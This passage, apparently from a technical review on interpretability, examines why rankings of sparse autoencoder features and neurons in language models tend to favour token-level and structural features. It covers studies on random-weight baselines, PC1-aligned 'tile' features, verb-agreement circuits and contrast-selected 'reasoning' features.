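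Features that meet the strict definition also have higher maximum activations than the rest, so they tend to rank higher in a list sorted by maximum. This is partly because the definition selects features with one outstanding activation. About two thirds of them track tokens between the thousandth and ten-thousandth most common, and only 5.7 percent track more common ones, so frequency alone doesn't explain them. Cho and colleagues suggest that models process very common function words through their context, which makes a dedicated feature for each less useful.

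### Concepts too rare for a feature

Rare concepts may get no feature at all. Templeton and colleagues found that the threshold frequency for a concept to get a feature was roughly one divided by the number of live features, and that this was similar for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. The threshold is about once per million tokens for the smallest SAE and once per 12 million for the largest. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs an SAE with roughly a billion live features.

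The threshold falls as the SAE grows, but even the largest SAE lacked features for about 40 percent of London's boroughs. Templeton and colleagues point out that an SAE can still capture information about something that has no feature of its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Someone reading the top of a list would see two general features and might not realise that they identify the city when combined.

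The SAEs' training data closely resembled the model's own, so Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell which of the two frequencies matters. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by using synthetic data with no language model behind it. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, made each active with a frequency between about 0.0003 and 6 percent, and trained four kinds of SAE on sums of the active directions. Each SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and the best, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent.

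SAE training can therefore favour frequent signals even when the data contain nothing resembling grammar or formatting. When every direction was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, but the other three designs still found almost none, so unequal frequencies weren't the only obstacle.

### Changing what the SAE has to learn

If common tokens take up features because the SAE has to reconstruct them, supplying them separately should free those features for other things. Dooms and Wilhelm add a lookup table with one learned vector for each token $t$ in the vocabulary:

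$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + \ell_t$$

The table supplies $\ell_t$, a standard reconstruction for that token, so the features only need to add what the context contributes. In the resulting SAEs, single tokens activated fewer than 5 percent of the features. These SAEs reconstructed equally well with about 25 percent fewer active features.

They also rated 20 features from each SAE, without knowing which SAE each came from, on a scale from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning. The average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for a TopK SAE and from 1.1 to 2.9 for a standard one. They advise caution because the samples are small. The standard SAE's table had also mistakenly stayed at its starting values during training.

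Some of the features that remained were structural. The ones Dooms and Wilhelm picked out as interesting include a feature for commas inside parentheses, one for the colon in a time of day, and one for punctuation that follows other punctuation. A lookup table can remove much of the pressure to learn token-identity features, but structural features remain because they depend on context.

Training on longer passages is a bigger change because it affects which information is useful to the SAE. Wang and colleagues tested whether features could be used to match two passages from the same document that shared few words. The SAE trained to predict a neighbouring passage ranked the correct match in its top five 77.0 percent of the time, compared with 64.1 percent for the best SAE trained on single tokens. Both used activations from the same layer of the same model, so the model's representations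 can't explain the difference.

### Ease of explanation

Researchers often test a feature's label by having a language model predict the feature's activity from it, and they may then sort features by how accurate the predictions are. A feature that is active only on the word "tasks" is easy to label and predict. A feature for evasive answers is harder, even if it works perfectly, because careful readers may disagree about which answers are evasive.

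In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how much such scores depend on what a model has learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same average size and spread as the trained ones, either throughout the model or everywhere except in the vectors for individual tokens. As a control, they replaced each token's vector in a trained model with fresh random noise, so that the same token had a different vector each time it occurred.

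For 100 features from each SAE, one language model wrote a label from example texts. It was then given texts with certain tokens marked and judged whether the feature was really active on them. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Random weights evidently preserve enough information about each token for an SAE to find features that are easy to label. In one copy with random weights, a feature in layer 24 was most active on the word "tasks", and one in layer 12 on the word "small".

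To measure how closely a feature is tied to particular tokens, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of its activity:

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log q_t$$

where $q_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation, over its strongest examples, that falls on token $t$. The value is zero for a feature that is active on only one token, and it rises as activity spreads over more. In the trained models, entropy increased with depth. In the random ones it was generally lower and did not increase in this way, so their features stayed close to single words.

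In the random copies of the largest model, features with higher entropy had lower explanation scores. A list sorted by explanation score would therefore start with single-word features. In the trained model the relationship was weaker, and some features had both varied activity and accurate labels. A list from a trained model may also favour simple features, but less strongly, and could include some abstract ones near the top. Heap and colleagues did not build such lists, so these rankings are inferred from their plots.

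They conclude only that average explanation scores can't establish whether SAEs find more in trained models than in models with random weights. Their experiments cover one family of models, one collection of text and one model for writing labels. They call the entropy analysis preliminary and note that entropy doesn't measure abstractness directly, since a feature active on many unrelated tokens would also have high entropy. In the smallest models, random weights led to relatively low explanation scores, in line with an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues for a one-layer transformer.

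Korznikov and colleagues found a similar problem when they randomised the SAE instead of the model. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B but kept one part at or near its random starting values, either the feature directions or the weights that determine when features are active. These restricted SAEs had an explanation score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A high explanation score therefore shows that a label fits a feature's activity, which is as easy to achieve for a feature that responds to a single word as for one that responds to an idea.

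## Are the top-ranked units the ones the model relies on?

A structural unit could rank high because the model relies on it, or because the score is higher for units that are active often or strongly, whatever they contribute to the output. Removing the unit should make predictions worse in the first case and change little in the second. The evidence is mixed. Removing the top neurons from the 2018 translation models did serious damage, but deleting five neurons with very large outputs from the last layer of GPT2-small did almost none. Retraining SAEs without the dense subspace showed that dense features come from something in the residual stream, but not that the model uses it.

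### Activity and effect in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues compared rankings by activation, ablation and attribution on single prompts. For the prompt 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels', they scored each feature by its effect on the logit of "sad" minus the logit of "happy". Ablation and attribution agreed on the top two features, one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness and grief. The sadness feature was active on the words "John feels", which suggests that the model had already partly inferred John's mood. Leaving out start-of-sequence features, the ranking by average activation put the features for "be" and "alone" in second and third place, and the sadness feature was not in its top three.

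The other prompt was "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The correct completion is "Sacramento", and the comparison was "Albany", the model's most likely wrong answer among single-token capitals. To answer, the model has to connect Bryant with California and California with its capital. The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team.

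The Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activation, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attribution. Attribution estimates the ablation effect, so its larger overlap mainly confirms that the estimate worked on this prompt. The smaller overlap for activation is more informative because it shows that a feature can be among the most active without doing much to favour Sacramento over Albany, though it doesn't show that the other seven features were structural.

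To check that the effects were specific to the question, Templeton and colleagues also asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team (the expected answer was "Boston"). The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect. Ablation therefore identified the features each question required, rather than every feature the model associates with Bryant.

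Templeton and colleagues admit that the capital example is "somewhat cherry-picked". With other comparison tokens, ablation and attribution also found broad features for trivia questions or places, which may lead the model to name a city instead of continuing with a true but pointless statement. For some other prompts, most of the top features related to the output or to low-level details of the input. The researchers suspect that the interesting steps there happened before or after the middle layer, where they trained their SAEs. Ranking features by effect can therefore still produce a list of word and formatting features, if that is what the layer contributes to the answer.

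### An effect on what?

The Claude rankings measure a feature's effect on the difference between two logits. Suppose that removing a feature lowers the logits of "Sacramento" and "Albany" by 2 each. Its ablation effect is then

$$(\ell_S - \ell_A) - \bigl[(\ell_S - 2) - (\ell_A - 2)\bigr] = 0$$

The feature scores zero even if the model can't write sensible text without it. Such a ranking will tend to leave out features that support the model's processing regardless of the answer.

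Other studies set a feature to zero and score it by the rise in cross-entropy, the average prediction error that a language model is trained to minimise. This score counts any damage to the predictions, so the same operation can remove general-purpose features from one list and put them at the top of another. Calling a unit "causally important" means little without specifying the output measure.

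### Important features that don't recur

Delisle and Tan ranked SAE features by this increase in cross-entropy in ten models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters: GPT-2, four Pythia models, two Llama models, two Gemma models and Qwen-2.5-7B. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active features per token on a middle layer of each model. For most models, they trained five SAEs with different random starting values and training data orders. They counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a feature in another SAE for the same model.

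In GPT-2, the features with the largest ablation effects were less likely than randomly chosen features to turn up again in another run. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match, compared with about 27 expected for 50 features chosen at random. Yet removing just one of the top 50 could raise perplexity by 17 percent.

In seven of the ten models, the top 50 features were shared less often than the dictionary as a whole. The problem was limited to the top of the list, but that is the part people read in a discovery list. In GPT-2, 5.5 percent of the top 50 features were shared, compared with 60.1 percent of the top 300 and 46.6 percent of the whole dictionary.

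The sharing rate tended to be lower in models where massive activations made one direction, the first principal component (PC1), account for more of the variance. PC1's share of the variance ranged from 70 percent in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B, and its correlation with the sharing rate of the top 50 was −0.93.

### Two features that rebuild one direction

A small example shows how a real and important signal can produce arbitrary features. Suppose that activations have two coordinates, PC1 is the first, and the SAE has to rebuild the vector (10, 0). It can use the directions (0.5, 0.866) and (0.5, −0.866), each of length one and each active at 10:

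$$10\,(0.5,\ 0.866) + 10\,(0.5,\ -0.866) = (10,\ 0)$$

The second coordinates cancel, so the reconstruction is perfect. If a researcher sets the first feature to zero, the reconstruction becomes (5, −8.66). Half of the PC1 signal is missing, and the second coordinate is −8.66 instead of 0.

The error from removing one feature grows as the directions point further away from PC1. With (0.1, 0.995) and (0.1, −0.995), each feature has to be active at 50 to rebuild (10, 0). Removing one leaves (5, −49.75) or (5, 49.75), an error of length 50, while removing both leaves (0, 0), an error of 10. Losing either feature therefore looks five times as damaging as losing the whole signal.

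The choice of directions is also arbitrary. With a third coordinate available, (0.5, 0, 0.866) and (0.5, 0, −0.866) rebuild the same signal equally well, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with the directions of the first pair, whose third coordinate is zero. Two SAEs could therefore both rebuild the signal perfectly and still have no matching features. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many TopK SAEs can rebuild a signal along one direction exactly, and that two of them can have directions arbitrarily close to perpendicular.

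In the real SAEs, they measured each feature's alignment with PC1 as the squared cosine between the two directions. Features with very low alignment were shared at the normal rate, and the few with an alignment above 0.6 recurred in every run. Each model had 38 to 106 features in between, which they call tiles, and at most 2.6 percent of these were shared in any model. Tiles made up about 1 percent of live features, but their share of the total ablation effect was 2 to 66 times their share of the dictionary.

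Two more experiments support the explanation that removing a tile disrupts a cancellation. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan split each of the top 50 features into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it. When they worked on one feature at a time, removing only the perpendicular part caused 92 percent as much damage as removing the whole feature, and removing only the PC1 part caused 5 percent as much. When they worked on all 50 together, removing the perpendicular parts caused 35 percent of the full damage, and removing the PC1 parts caused 78 percent. The shares don't have to add up to 100 percent because the model isn't linear. We would expect this reversal if the perpendicular parts largely cancel while all the features are present, as in the example.

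### The model needs the signal, not the features

The model needs PC1 itself, although the large ablation effects might suggest that only the SAE's way of rebuilding it matters. In the original models, without any SAE, Delisle and Tan replaced each token's PC1 value with the average over all tokens. Cross-entropy rose from 3.93 to 4.73 in GPT-2, from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Doing the same to a random direction changed cross-entropy by at most 0.01 in these three models.

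When they instead used the average over tokens at the same position, GPT-2 and Llama performed almost exactly as before, though Qwen's cross-entropy was still 4.44. GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B therefore depend on a signal that carries almost no information about a text beyond each token's position, just as Llama 2 7B depends on its massive activations. The high ranks here reflect both the model's reliance on this structural signal and the SAE's arbitrary division of it among dozens of features, which then take most of the top places.

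Some of these features respond to the first token rather than to punctuation. In Llama-3.1-8B, 62 tiles were active almost exclusively on the start-of-sequence token. In GPT-2, PC1's share of the variance fell from 97 to 4 percent when Delisle and Tan left out the first position, which suggests that the first token accounts for PC1's large share there. Leaving out that position made little difference in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the share stayed at 99.7 percent, or in Pythia-1.4B, where it fell from 96 to 92 percent. Other tokens must therefore contribute to PC1 in these two models, but the paper doesn't establish whether they are delimiters.

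### Repairing the ranking

Delisle and Tan tested two main repairs. One is to remove PC1 before training. For a centred activation vector $x$ and the PC1 direction $v_1$, of length one, the SAE has to rebuild

$$x_\perp = x - (v_1 \cdot x)\,v_1$$

and the researcher adds the missing part back to the SAE's output before passing it to the model. The model still receives the signal it needs, but the SAE no longer has to represent it. The other repair needs no retraining. It leaves the SAE as it is and excludes every feature with a PC1 alignment of 0.01 or more from the ranking, which removed between 0.7 and 3.9 percent of the live features.

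The table gives the share of features with a match in another run, in percent.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Whole dictionary | Top 50 | Top 50, PC1 removed before training | Top 50, aligned features excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 47.8 | 6.0 | 99.5 | 95.0 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 73.0 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9 | 66.2 | 39.5 | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4 | 62.9 | 6.0 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
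| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1 | 58.1 | 87.0 | 93.5 | 96.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0 | 58.1 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 92.0 |

Llama's rate was 39.5 percent when the ranking included all live features and 56 percent when it included only the 1,500 with the largest mean squared activation. Ignoring the first position when computing the ablation effects raised GPT-2's rate from 5.5 to 70 percent. This seems less promising for models such as Qwen, in which PC1 remains dominant at later positions.

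After either repair, the top-ranked features had much smaller individual effects. In GPT-2, the average increase in cross-entropy for a top-50 feature fell from 0.097 to 0.013 when the ranking excluded the aligned features. Most of the original list's apparent importance therefore came from tiles.

Retraining without PC1 also improved the SAEs. Replacing Qwen's activations with the SAE's reconstruction caused 44 percent less damage than before. This room for improvement was not apparent from the usual measure of SAE quality, the share of total variance explained. Qwen's original SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside PC1. The variance outside PC1 is only about 0.11 percent of the total, so missing a third of it lowers that figure by less than 0.04 percentage points. A ranking of the features in such an SAE can therefore omit much of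 what the model represents, even though the reconstruction looks almost perfect.

Features that recur aren't necessarily useful, so Delisle and Tan also tested whether the new lists contained features that control grammar. They took pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, and chose five features from each top 50. They copied these features' activations from one sentence to the other. They counted the edit as a success if it made the model switch between "is" and "are", and if the model didn't switch when the copied activations came from a sentence in which only some other noun had changed.

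With the original lists, the success rate was zero in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Excluding the aligned features raised it to 9.0, 31.9 and 4.2 percent, respectively. The rate was about 64 percent in Gemma-2-2B with or without a repair, and zero in Pythia-160M either way. When the edits were made twice as strong, success with the aligned features excluded rose to 49 percent in GPT-2 and 73 percent in Pythia-1.4B, but it stayed at zero with the original lists. The SAEs for these models therefore contained features that could change the verb, but the tiles had displaced them from the top 50.

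Labels improved less consistently. For GPT-2, the Pythia models and Qwen, a language model could predict the activity of the top 100 features from their labels more accurately after retraining without PC1. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC of these predictions fell from 0.84 to 0.74, probably because the original Llama list contained many features for the start-of-sequence token, which are very easy to describe.

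### Where the problem doesn't appear

The two Gemma models did not show the problem when Delisle and Tan ranked features by setting them to zero. This fits the explanation, since PC1 is less dominant in these models. But the result depended on the score. When they ranked features by activation times gradient, which is closely related to attribution, each model's top 50 features were shared less often than features in the whole dictionary (45.5 percent in the smaller model and 16 percent in the larger).

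The instability also depends on the type of SAE. A TopK SAE limits the number of active features but not the size of their activations. In the example above, the two features with first coordinate 0.5 need a total activation of 20 to rebuild (10, 0), and the two with first coordinate 0.1 need 100. A single feature pointing along PC1 needs 10, so a penalty on the sum of activations, as in the original SAE design, favours the single feature. SAEs of that design had sharing rates of 95 to 100 percent for the top 50 features in all eight models tested. The Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs also used such a penalty, so the instability probably didn't affect their rankings much.

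Adding the penalty to GPT-2's TopK SAEs raised the sharing rate from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. But features with an alignment between 0.01 and 0.3 still filled 73 percent of the top 50, down from 94 percent. With the penalty, an SAE had about 1,300 such features instead of 65, and many of them may therefore do more than rebuild PC1. Still, a list can become reproducible without depending much less on PC1.

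The result can depend heavily on how a researcher removes a feature. Besides setting features to zero, Delisle and Tan tried replacing each nonzero activation with another nonzero value that the same feature had taken elsewhere. In GPT-2, 83 percent of the top 50 were then shared, even without a repair. Massive activations are nearly constant from text to text, so exchanging one typical value for another probably leaves most of the cancellation intact. In Pythia-1.4B, however, only 27.5 percent were shared with this method, compared with 95.5 percent after retraining without PC1.

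The result also depends on depth. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounts for only 11 percent of the variance, 96 percent of the top 50 were shared without any repair. Many publicly released SAEs also normalise activations or leave out extreme ones in training. Delisle and Tan measured how well such SAEs reconstruct activations, but not whether their top-ranked features recur, so it is unclear how many existing discovery lists have this problem.

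### When grammar belongs at the top

The features discussed so far were all learned by SAEs. Neurons are part of the model itself, so a high-ranking neuron can't be an artefact of SAE training. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used attribution to find the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has" because "secretaries" is plural.

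For each sentence $x$ they made a twin $x'$ in which the subject had the other number. They scored a neuron with activation $a$ by

$$\hat{A} = \bigl[a(x) - a(x')\bigr]\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

where $m$ is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. They computed the gradient with a method called RelP, which treats the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of each neuron's activation function as constants. The model is then much closer to linear, and a single gradient computation is enough. A neuron that responds equally to "secretary" and "secretaries" scores zero, as does one that can't affect the choice of verb.

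To test the ranking, the researchers kept the highest-scoring neurons and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. Keeping about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each word, preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing only those 200 removed nearly all of the preference. This is much stronger evidence that the model relies on these neurons than high activation is, because it shows that they are close to both sufficient and necessary for this choice.

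Many of the neurons near the top of this ranking track grammar. At the subject, for example, a neuron in layer 17 is active on plural nouns in several languages, and one in layer 19 responds to plural subjects. At the last word before the verb, a neuron in layer 29 is active before forms of "be" in several languages. These structural neurons belong at the top because the task is to choose a verb form, and it would be suspicious if neurons for offices or cars ranked first instead.

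The automatic label for the plural-noun neuron begins "words indicating qualities or categories", and the one for the plural-subject neuron begins "direct references to objects or concepts". Neither label mentions grammatical number, and both could seem semantic. Anyone who counted structural neurons from these labels would miss two of the clearest cases, though they would be more likely to notice a neuron for commas.

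The size of the circuit also depended on how the researchers calculated attribution. With integrated gradients, an older method that averages gradients over several steps, they needed somewhat more neurons than SAE features to reproduce the model's behaviour. With RelP, they needed about the same number of each. Some of the apparent advantage of SAE features over neurons came from the attribution method.

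In a question similar to the one about Kobe Bryant, Arora and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Attribution selected 257 neurons. From these, they picked by hand 23 with particularly meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons that promote the answer "Austin". Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they weakened the Texas group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. The model evidently uses these neurons, but the researchers chose them for their labels, so they don't show what a typical neuron among the 257 represents.

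Before tracing this circuit, the team removed 12 neurons by hand. They judged these neurons uninformative about any particular task because they were always active and appeared in the circuits for every dataset, at many token positions. The score in this experiment was based on the sum of the five highest logits instead of a difference between two, so a neuron that raised all five would get full credit. Leaving such neurons out makes the circuit easier to read. But their high attribution suggests that the model relies on them for these answers too, and the experiment doesn't show that it could give the same answers without them.

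## Does comparing texts with and without a concept remove the skew?

Some units are active on almost any text, and Arora and colleagues removed 12 such neurons by hand before tracing their circuit. A contrast ranking should remove them automatically, because a unit that behaves the same way in both sets of texts scores close to zero. But two sets of texts rarely differ only in the concept.

### What cancels and what remains

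Suppose that several properties of a text add to a unit's activation, such as its topic or a numbered list. Let $g_{ik}$ be the amount that property $k$ adds to unit $i$, and let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the shares of texts with that property in the concept set and the comparison set. The difference in means is then

$$\Delta_i = \sum_k g_{ik}\,(p_k - q_k)$$

A property that is equally common in both sets doesn't affect the score, however strongly the unit responds to it. But any property that is more common in one set can affect the score just as the concept does. If 80 percent of the concept texts and 20 percent of the others contain a numbered list, a unit that adds 10 for a list scores 6. A unit that responds only to the concept, adding 5, scores 5. Cohen's d corrects for the difference in scale, but the list unit would still have a d of 1.5, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8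 a large effect. As with the invented line-break unit, a high score under the better scoring rule doesn't show whether the unit responds to the concept or to some other difference between the texts.

### A hundred supposed reasoning features

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have looked for SAE features that represent this reasoning. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, noticed that these models often use words associated with human reasoning, and scored features by how active they were when those words appeared. Other teams choose features by comparing reasoning with text that contains none. Ma and colleagues tested whether features chosen this way track reasoning.

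The reasoning texts came from two collections: s1K, which has 1,000 hard mathematics problems with worked solutions, and General Inquiry, which has 6,000 questions and answers on many subjects. The comparison texts came from the Pile, a large collection of general text. The researchers sampled 1,000 texts from each collection, cut them to 64 tokens, and ranked features by Cohen's d. To qualify, a feature also needed a d of at least 0.3, an AUROC of at least 0.6 and a statistically significant difference. The main experiments covered seven combinations of model and layer. In each, the top 100 features had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04, so the comparison did find features that separate the two kinds of text.

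These sets differ in subject, tone and layout as well as in reasoning. Comparing answers to the same questions, with and without reasoning, would have been better controlled. Some earlier studies did compare reasoning with direct answers, so the results of Ma and colleagues may overstate the problem for those studies. The choice of texts clearly affected the lists. For each of six combinations of Gemma model and layer, the top 100 features for mathematics and the top 100 for general questions had only 11 to 32 in common. The lists should have overlapped more if they mainly reflected reasoning.

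### Inserting a few words

A feature that represents reasoning shouldn't activate just because a few words typical of reasoning texts appear in other text. For each feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most and inserted some of them into texts from the Pile. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text or replacing other words with them. They compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones and kept the result of the most effective method.

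The table gives the percentage of top-ranked features that became more active, with a d of at least 0.2. The last two columns give the percentage that get more than half of their total activation from 30 tokens.

| Model and layer | Inserted tokens, s1K | Inserted tokens, General Inquiry | 30 tokens, s1K | 30 tokens, General Inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, 17 | 79 | 83 | 41 | 73 |
| Gemma-3-12B, 22 | 45 | 56 | 30 | 73 |
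| Gemma-3-12B, 27 | 75 | 64 | 41 | 78 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 17 | 90 | 79 | 32 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 22 | 90 | 78 | 47 | 69 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 27 | 89 | 72 | 48 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 19 | 77 | 59 | 52 | 69 |

Between 45 and 90 percent of the features responded to inserted tokens, and between 30 and 78 percent had activity concentrated on 30 tokens. In two older Gemma-2 models, the share that responded to inserted tokens was as low as 43 percent.

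The first range includes some small effects. If activations were normally distributed, a d of 0.2 would mean that a random altered text activates the feature more than a random unaltered one only 56 percent of the time. With a d of 0.8, this would rise to 71 percent. Between 23 and 66 percent of the features in the main experiments had a d of at least 0.8, compared with only 1 to 8 percent in the Gemma-2 models. With 500 texts in each group, even the small effects are unlikely to be due to chance. But the altered texts were compared with unaltered ones, not with texts that had unrelated words inserted, so features that react to any odd insertion would also count.

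Mean activations can also overstate how closely the texts match after insertion. In layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, insertion raised the mean activation of the s1K features from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning texts. The median rose from 26 to 69, less than half the 144 on reasoning texts. A few very large activations probably account for much of the match in the means.

The two halves of the table measure different things. The General Inquiry features have more concentrated activity in all seven rows, yet in five, fewer of them respond to insertion. This may be because some features are active on a few words only in the right context, for example on "first" when it introduces a plan. The 30 to 78 percent therefore can't all be counted as token-identity features, which would respond to their words anywhere.

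Changing the scoring rule didn't remove the skew. Ma and colleagues repeated the s1K experiment on layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B, ranking features by AUROC and then by how much more often they were active on reasoning texts. Insertion activated 95 and 96 percent of the features, respectively, compared with 90 percent under Cohen's d. All three rules compare the same two sets of texts, so any difference between the sets can affect all of them.

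### Rewriting the texts

Some features hardly responded to insertion. Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 of these in each main experiment, 248 in total, using the language model Gemini 3 Pro. They gave Gemini texts that activated a feature, and it generated a hypothesis about what the feature detected. It then wrote non-reasoning texts intended to activate the feature, and paraphrased reasoning texts so that the feature would stay inactive. A non-reasoning text succeeded if it activated the feature above half of the feature's maximum on reasoning texts, and a paraphrase succeeded if activation stayed below 5 percent of that maximum. Gemini made five attempts of each kind per round, and the search stopped after three successes of each kind or after ten rounds.

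None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and neither did any of the 126 that the team tested in three other models and with the other scoring rules. One feature in Gemma-3-4B was active on both plans for answering a question and directions to a ruined temple, because both used the construction "to do X, you first need to do Y". Another was active on instructions for packing china that contained the words "separately" and "individually".

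This test is demanding, because a feature that missed only 10 percent of such paraphrases would still produce three failures in 50 attempts about 89 percent of the time. But across 153 features, three quarters of the searches ended within two rounds, or ten attempts of each kind. A feature with a 10 percent error rate would produce three failures in ten attempts only about 7 percent of the time, so most of these features seem to make errors fairly often, at least on texts aimed at their weak points.

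The rewritten texts may not always include or exclude reasoning as intended. Instructions for packing china describe a plan, and planning could count as reasoning. Some paraphrases also drop the reasoning along with the wording. For one feature, a text in which the model thinks through how to answer a question became a plain list of uses for machine learning in healthcare. A reasoning feature should be inactive on that list. Gemini also made the final classification, so its criteria for reasoning affected both the tests and the conclusions. The results are good evidence that the labels were too broad, but weaker evidence that every feature tracks only style.

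Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion in a similar way. They don't rule out features that mix verbal cues with some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning that the model spreads over many features.

### A partial reply

*Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) is the closest thing to a published reply. They repeated the insertion test for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and got almost the same result. They found a large effect for 46 features, a medium one for 12, a small one for 21 and none for 21, compared with 46, 12, 19 and 23 in the original test.

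They then measured how much context each feature uses. For a feature with activation $z$ at some token, they computed how sensitive $z$ is to the initial vector $x_t$ of each token up to that point, turned these sensitivities into shares $p_t$, and took the entropy:

$$p_t = \frac{\|\partial z/\partial x_t\|^2}{\sum_s \|\partial z/\partial x_s\|^2}, \qquad H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

The result is 0 bits if only one token matters and 7 bits if 128 tokens matter equally. A feature for the name "Robert" in Gemma-2-2B scores about 1 bit, and one for expressions of uncertainty scores about 5.

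Features with a large insertion effect averaged 4.38 bits and those with none averaged 4.68, roughly equivalent to equal influence from 21 and 26 tokens respectively. The difference is small, though consistent enough to give an AUROC of 0.73. Features that respond to a few inserted words evidently also use much of the surrounding text, so most of them are probably not simple word detectors.

Lin and colleagues also compared how much activation a feature kept when they paraphrased a text with how much it kept when they shuffled the words. Features less sensitive to insertion tended to do better on paraphrases, so the contrast list seems to contain some features tied more closely to wording than others. But using a lot of context doesn't make a feature semantic, since a feature that tracks the distance from the start of a paragraph also needs context. In another contrast list they checked,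 most features were active almost only at the first position of the text.

Showing that a feature changes the model's behaviour doesn't prove that its label is correct either. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that features associated with reasoning can change a model's reasoning or strategy, but that tests with inserted cues and paraphrases can still cast doubt on their labels. When Lin and colleagues amplified the 20 percent of features that used the most context, the DeepSeek model's accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 86.5 to 91.1 percent. Amplifying randomly chosen features raised it to 90.1 percent.

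### How an SAE can keep the cue and lose the concept

A contrast can only select features that the SAE has learned. Ma and colleagues show mathematically why these might represent a verbal cue better than the reasoning that comes with it. They model an activation vector as a cue along one fixed direction plus reasoning that varies across $k-1$ other directions:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the cue direction, and $g$ is a random vector with an average squared length of one. The SAE is assumed to have a feature for every direction, all at right angles to each other. The penalty $\lambda$ on activity then moves each coordinate towards zero by $\lambda/2$, or sets it to zero if its magnitude is less than $\lambda/2$.

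If $a = 10$, $b = 10$ and there are 100 reasoning directions, the cue and the reasoning have the same average squared length of 100, but each reasoning coordinate has a typical size of only 1. With $\lambda/2 = 2$, the cue's activation falls from 10 to 8, which preserves 64 percent of its squared length. Nearly all the reasoning coordinates become zero, and only about 1.2 percent of their combined squared length remains. A contrast of the resulting features would find the cue, even though half of the original signal was reasoning. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK SAEs.

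The argument depends on reasoning being spread thinly over many directions. If a model represented a reasoning behavior such as backtracking along one stable direction, the penalty would affect it just as it affects a cue. Nobody has measured which of these is closer to the truth, so the argument offers a possible explanation for the test results but doesn't independently confirm them.

### Good and bad solutions

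A researcher could avoid some of these differences by comparing better reasoning with worse reasoning. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) used attempts at problems from a reinforcement learning run, each with a numerical reward. They chose 1,000 attempts with a reward of at least 2 and 1,000 with a reward of at most 0.5, and trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these texts.

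The researchers measured separation with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 if texts are much nearer to their own class than to the other, and close to 0 if the classes overlap. With all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005. It was 0.79 after they kept only the features that individually separated the classes and plotted the texts with them. That score is less impressive than it looks because they had chosen the features for separating these same texts.

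The good solutions were also much more likely to be finished. The model had put its answer in a box, a common format for mathematical answers, in 99 percent of the good solutions and 69 percent of the bad ones. It had closed the section reserved for reasoning in all the good ones and 83 percent of the bad ones. The good solutions were also longer, with a median of 1,211 words against 453. A feature active only when a text contained a boxed answer would have an AUROC of 0.65, enough to meet the AUROC requirement that Ma and colleagues set for a candidate reasoning feature.

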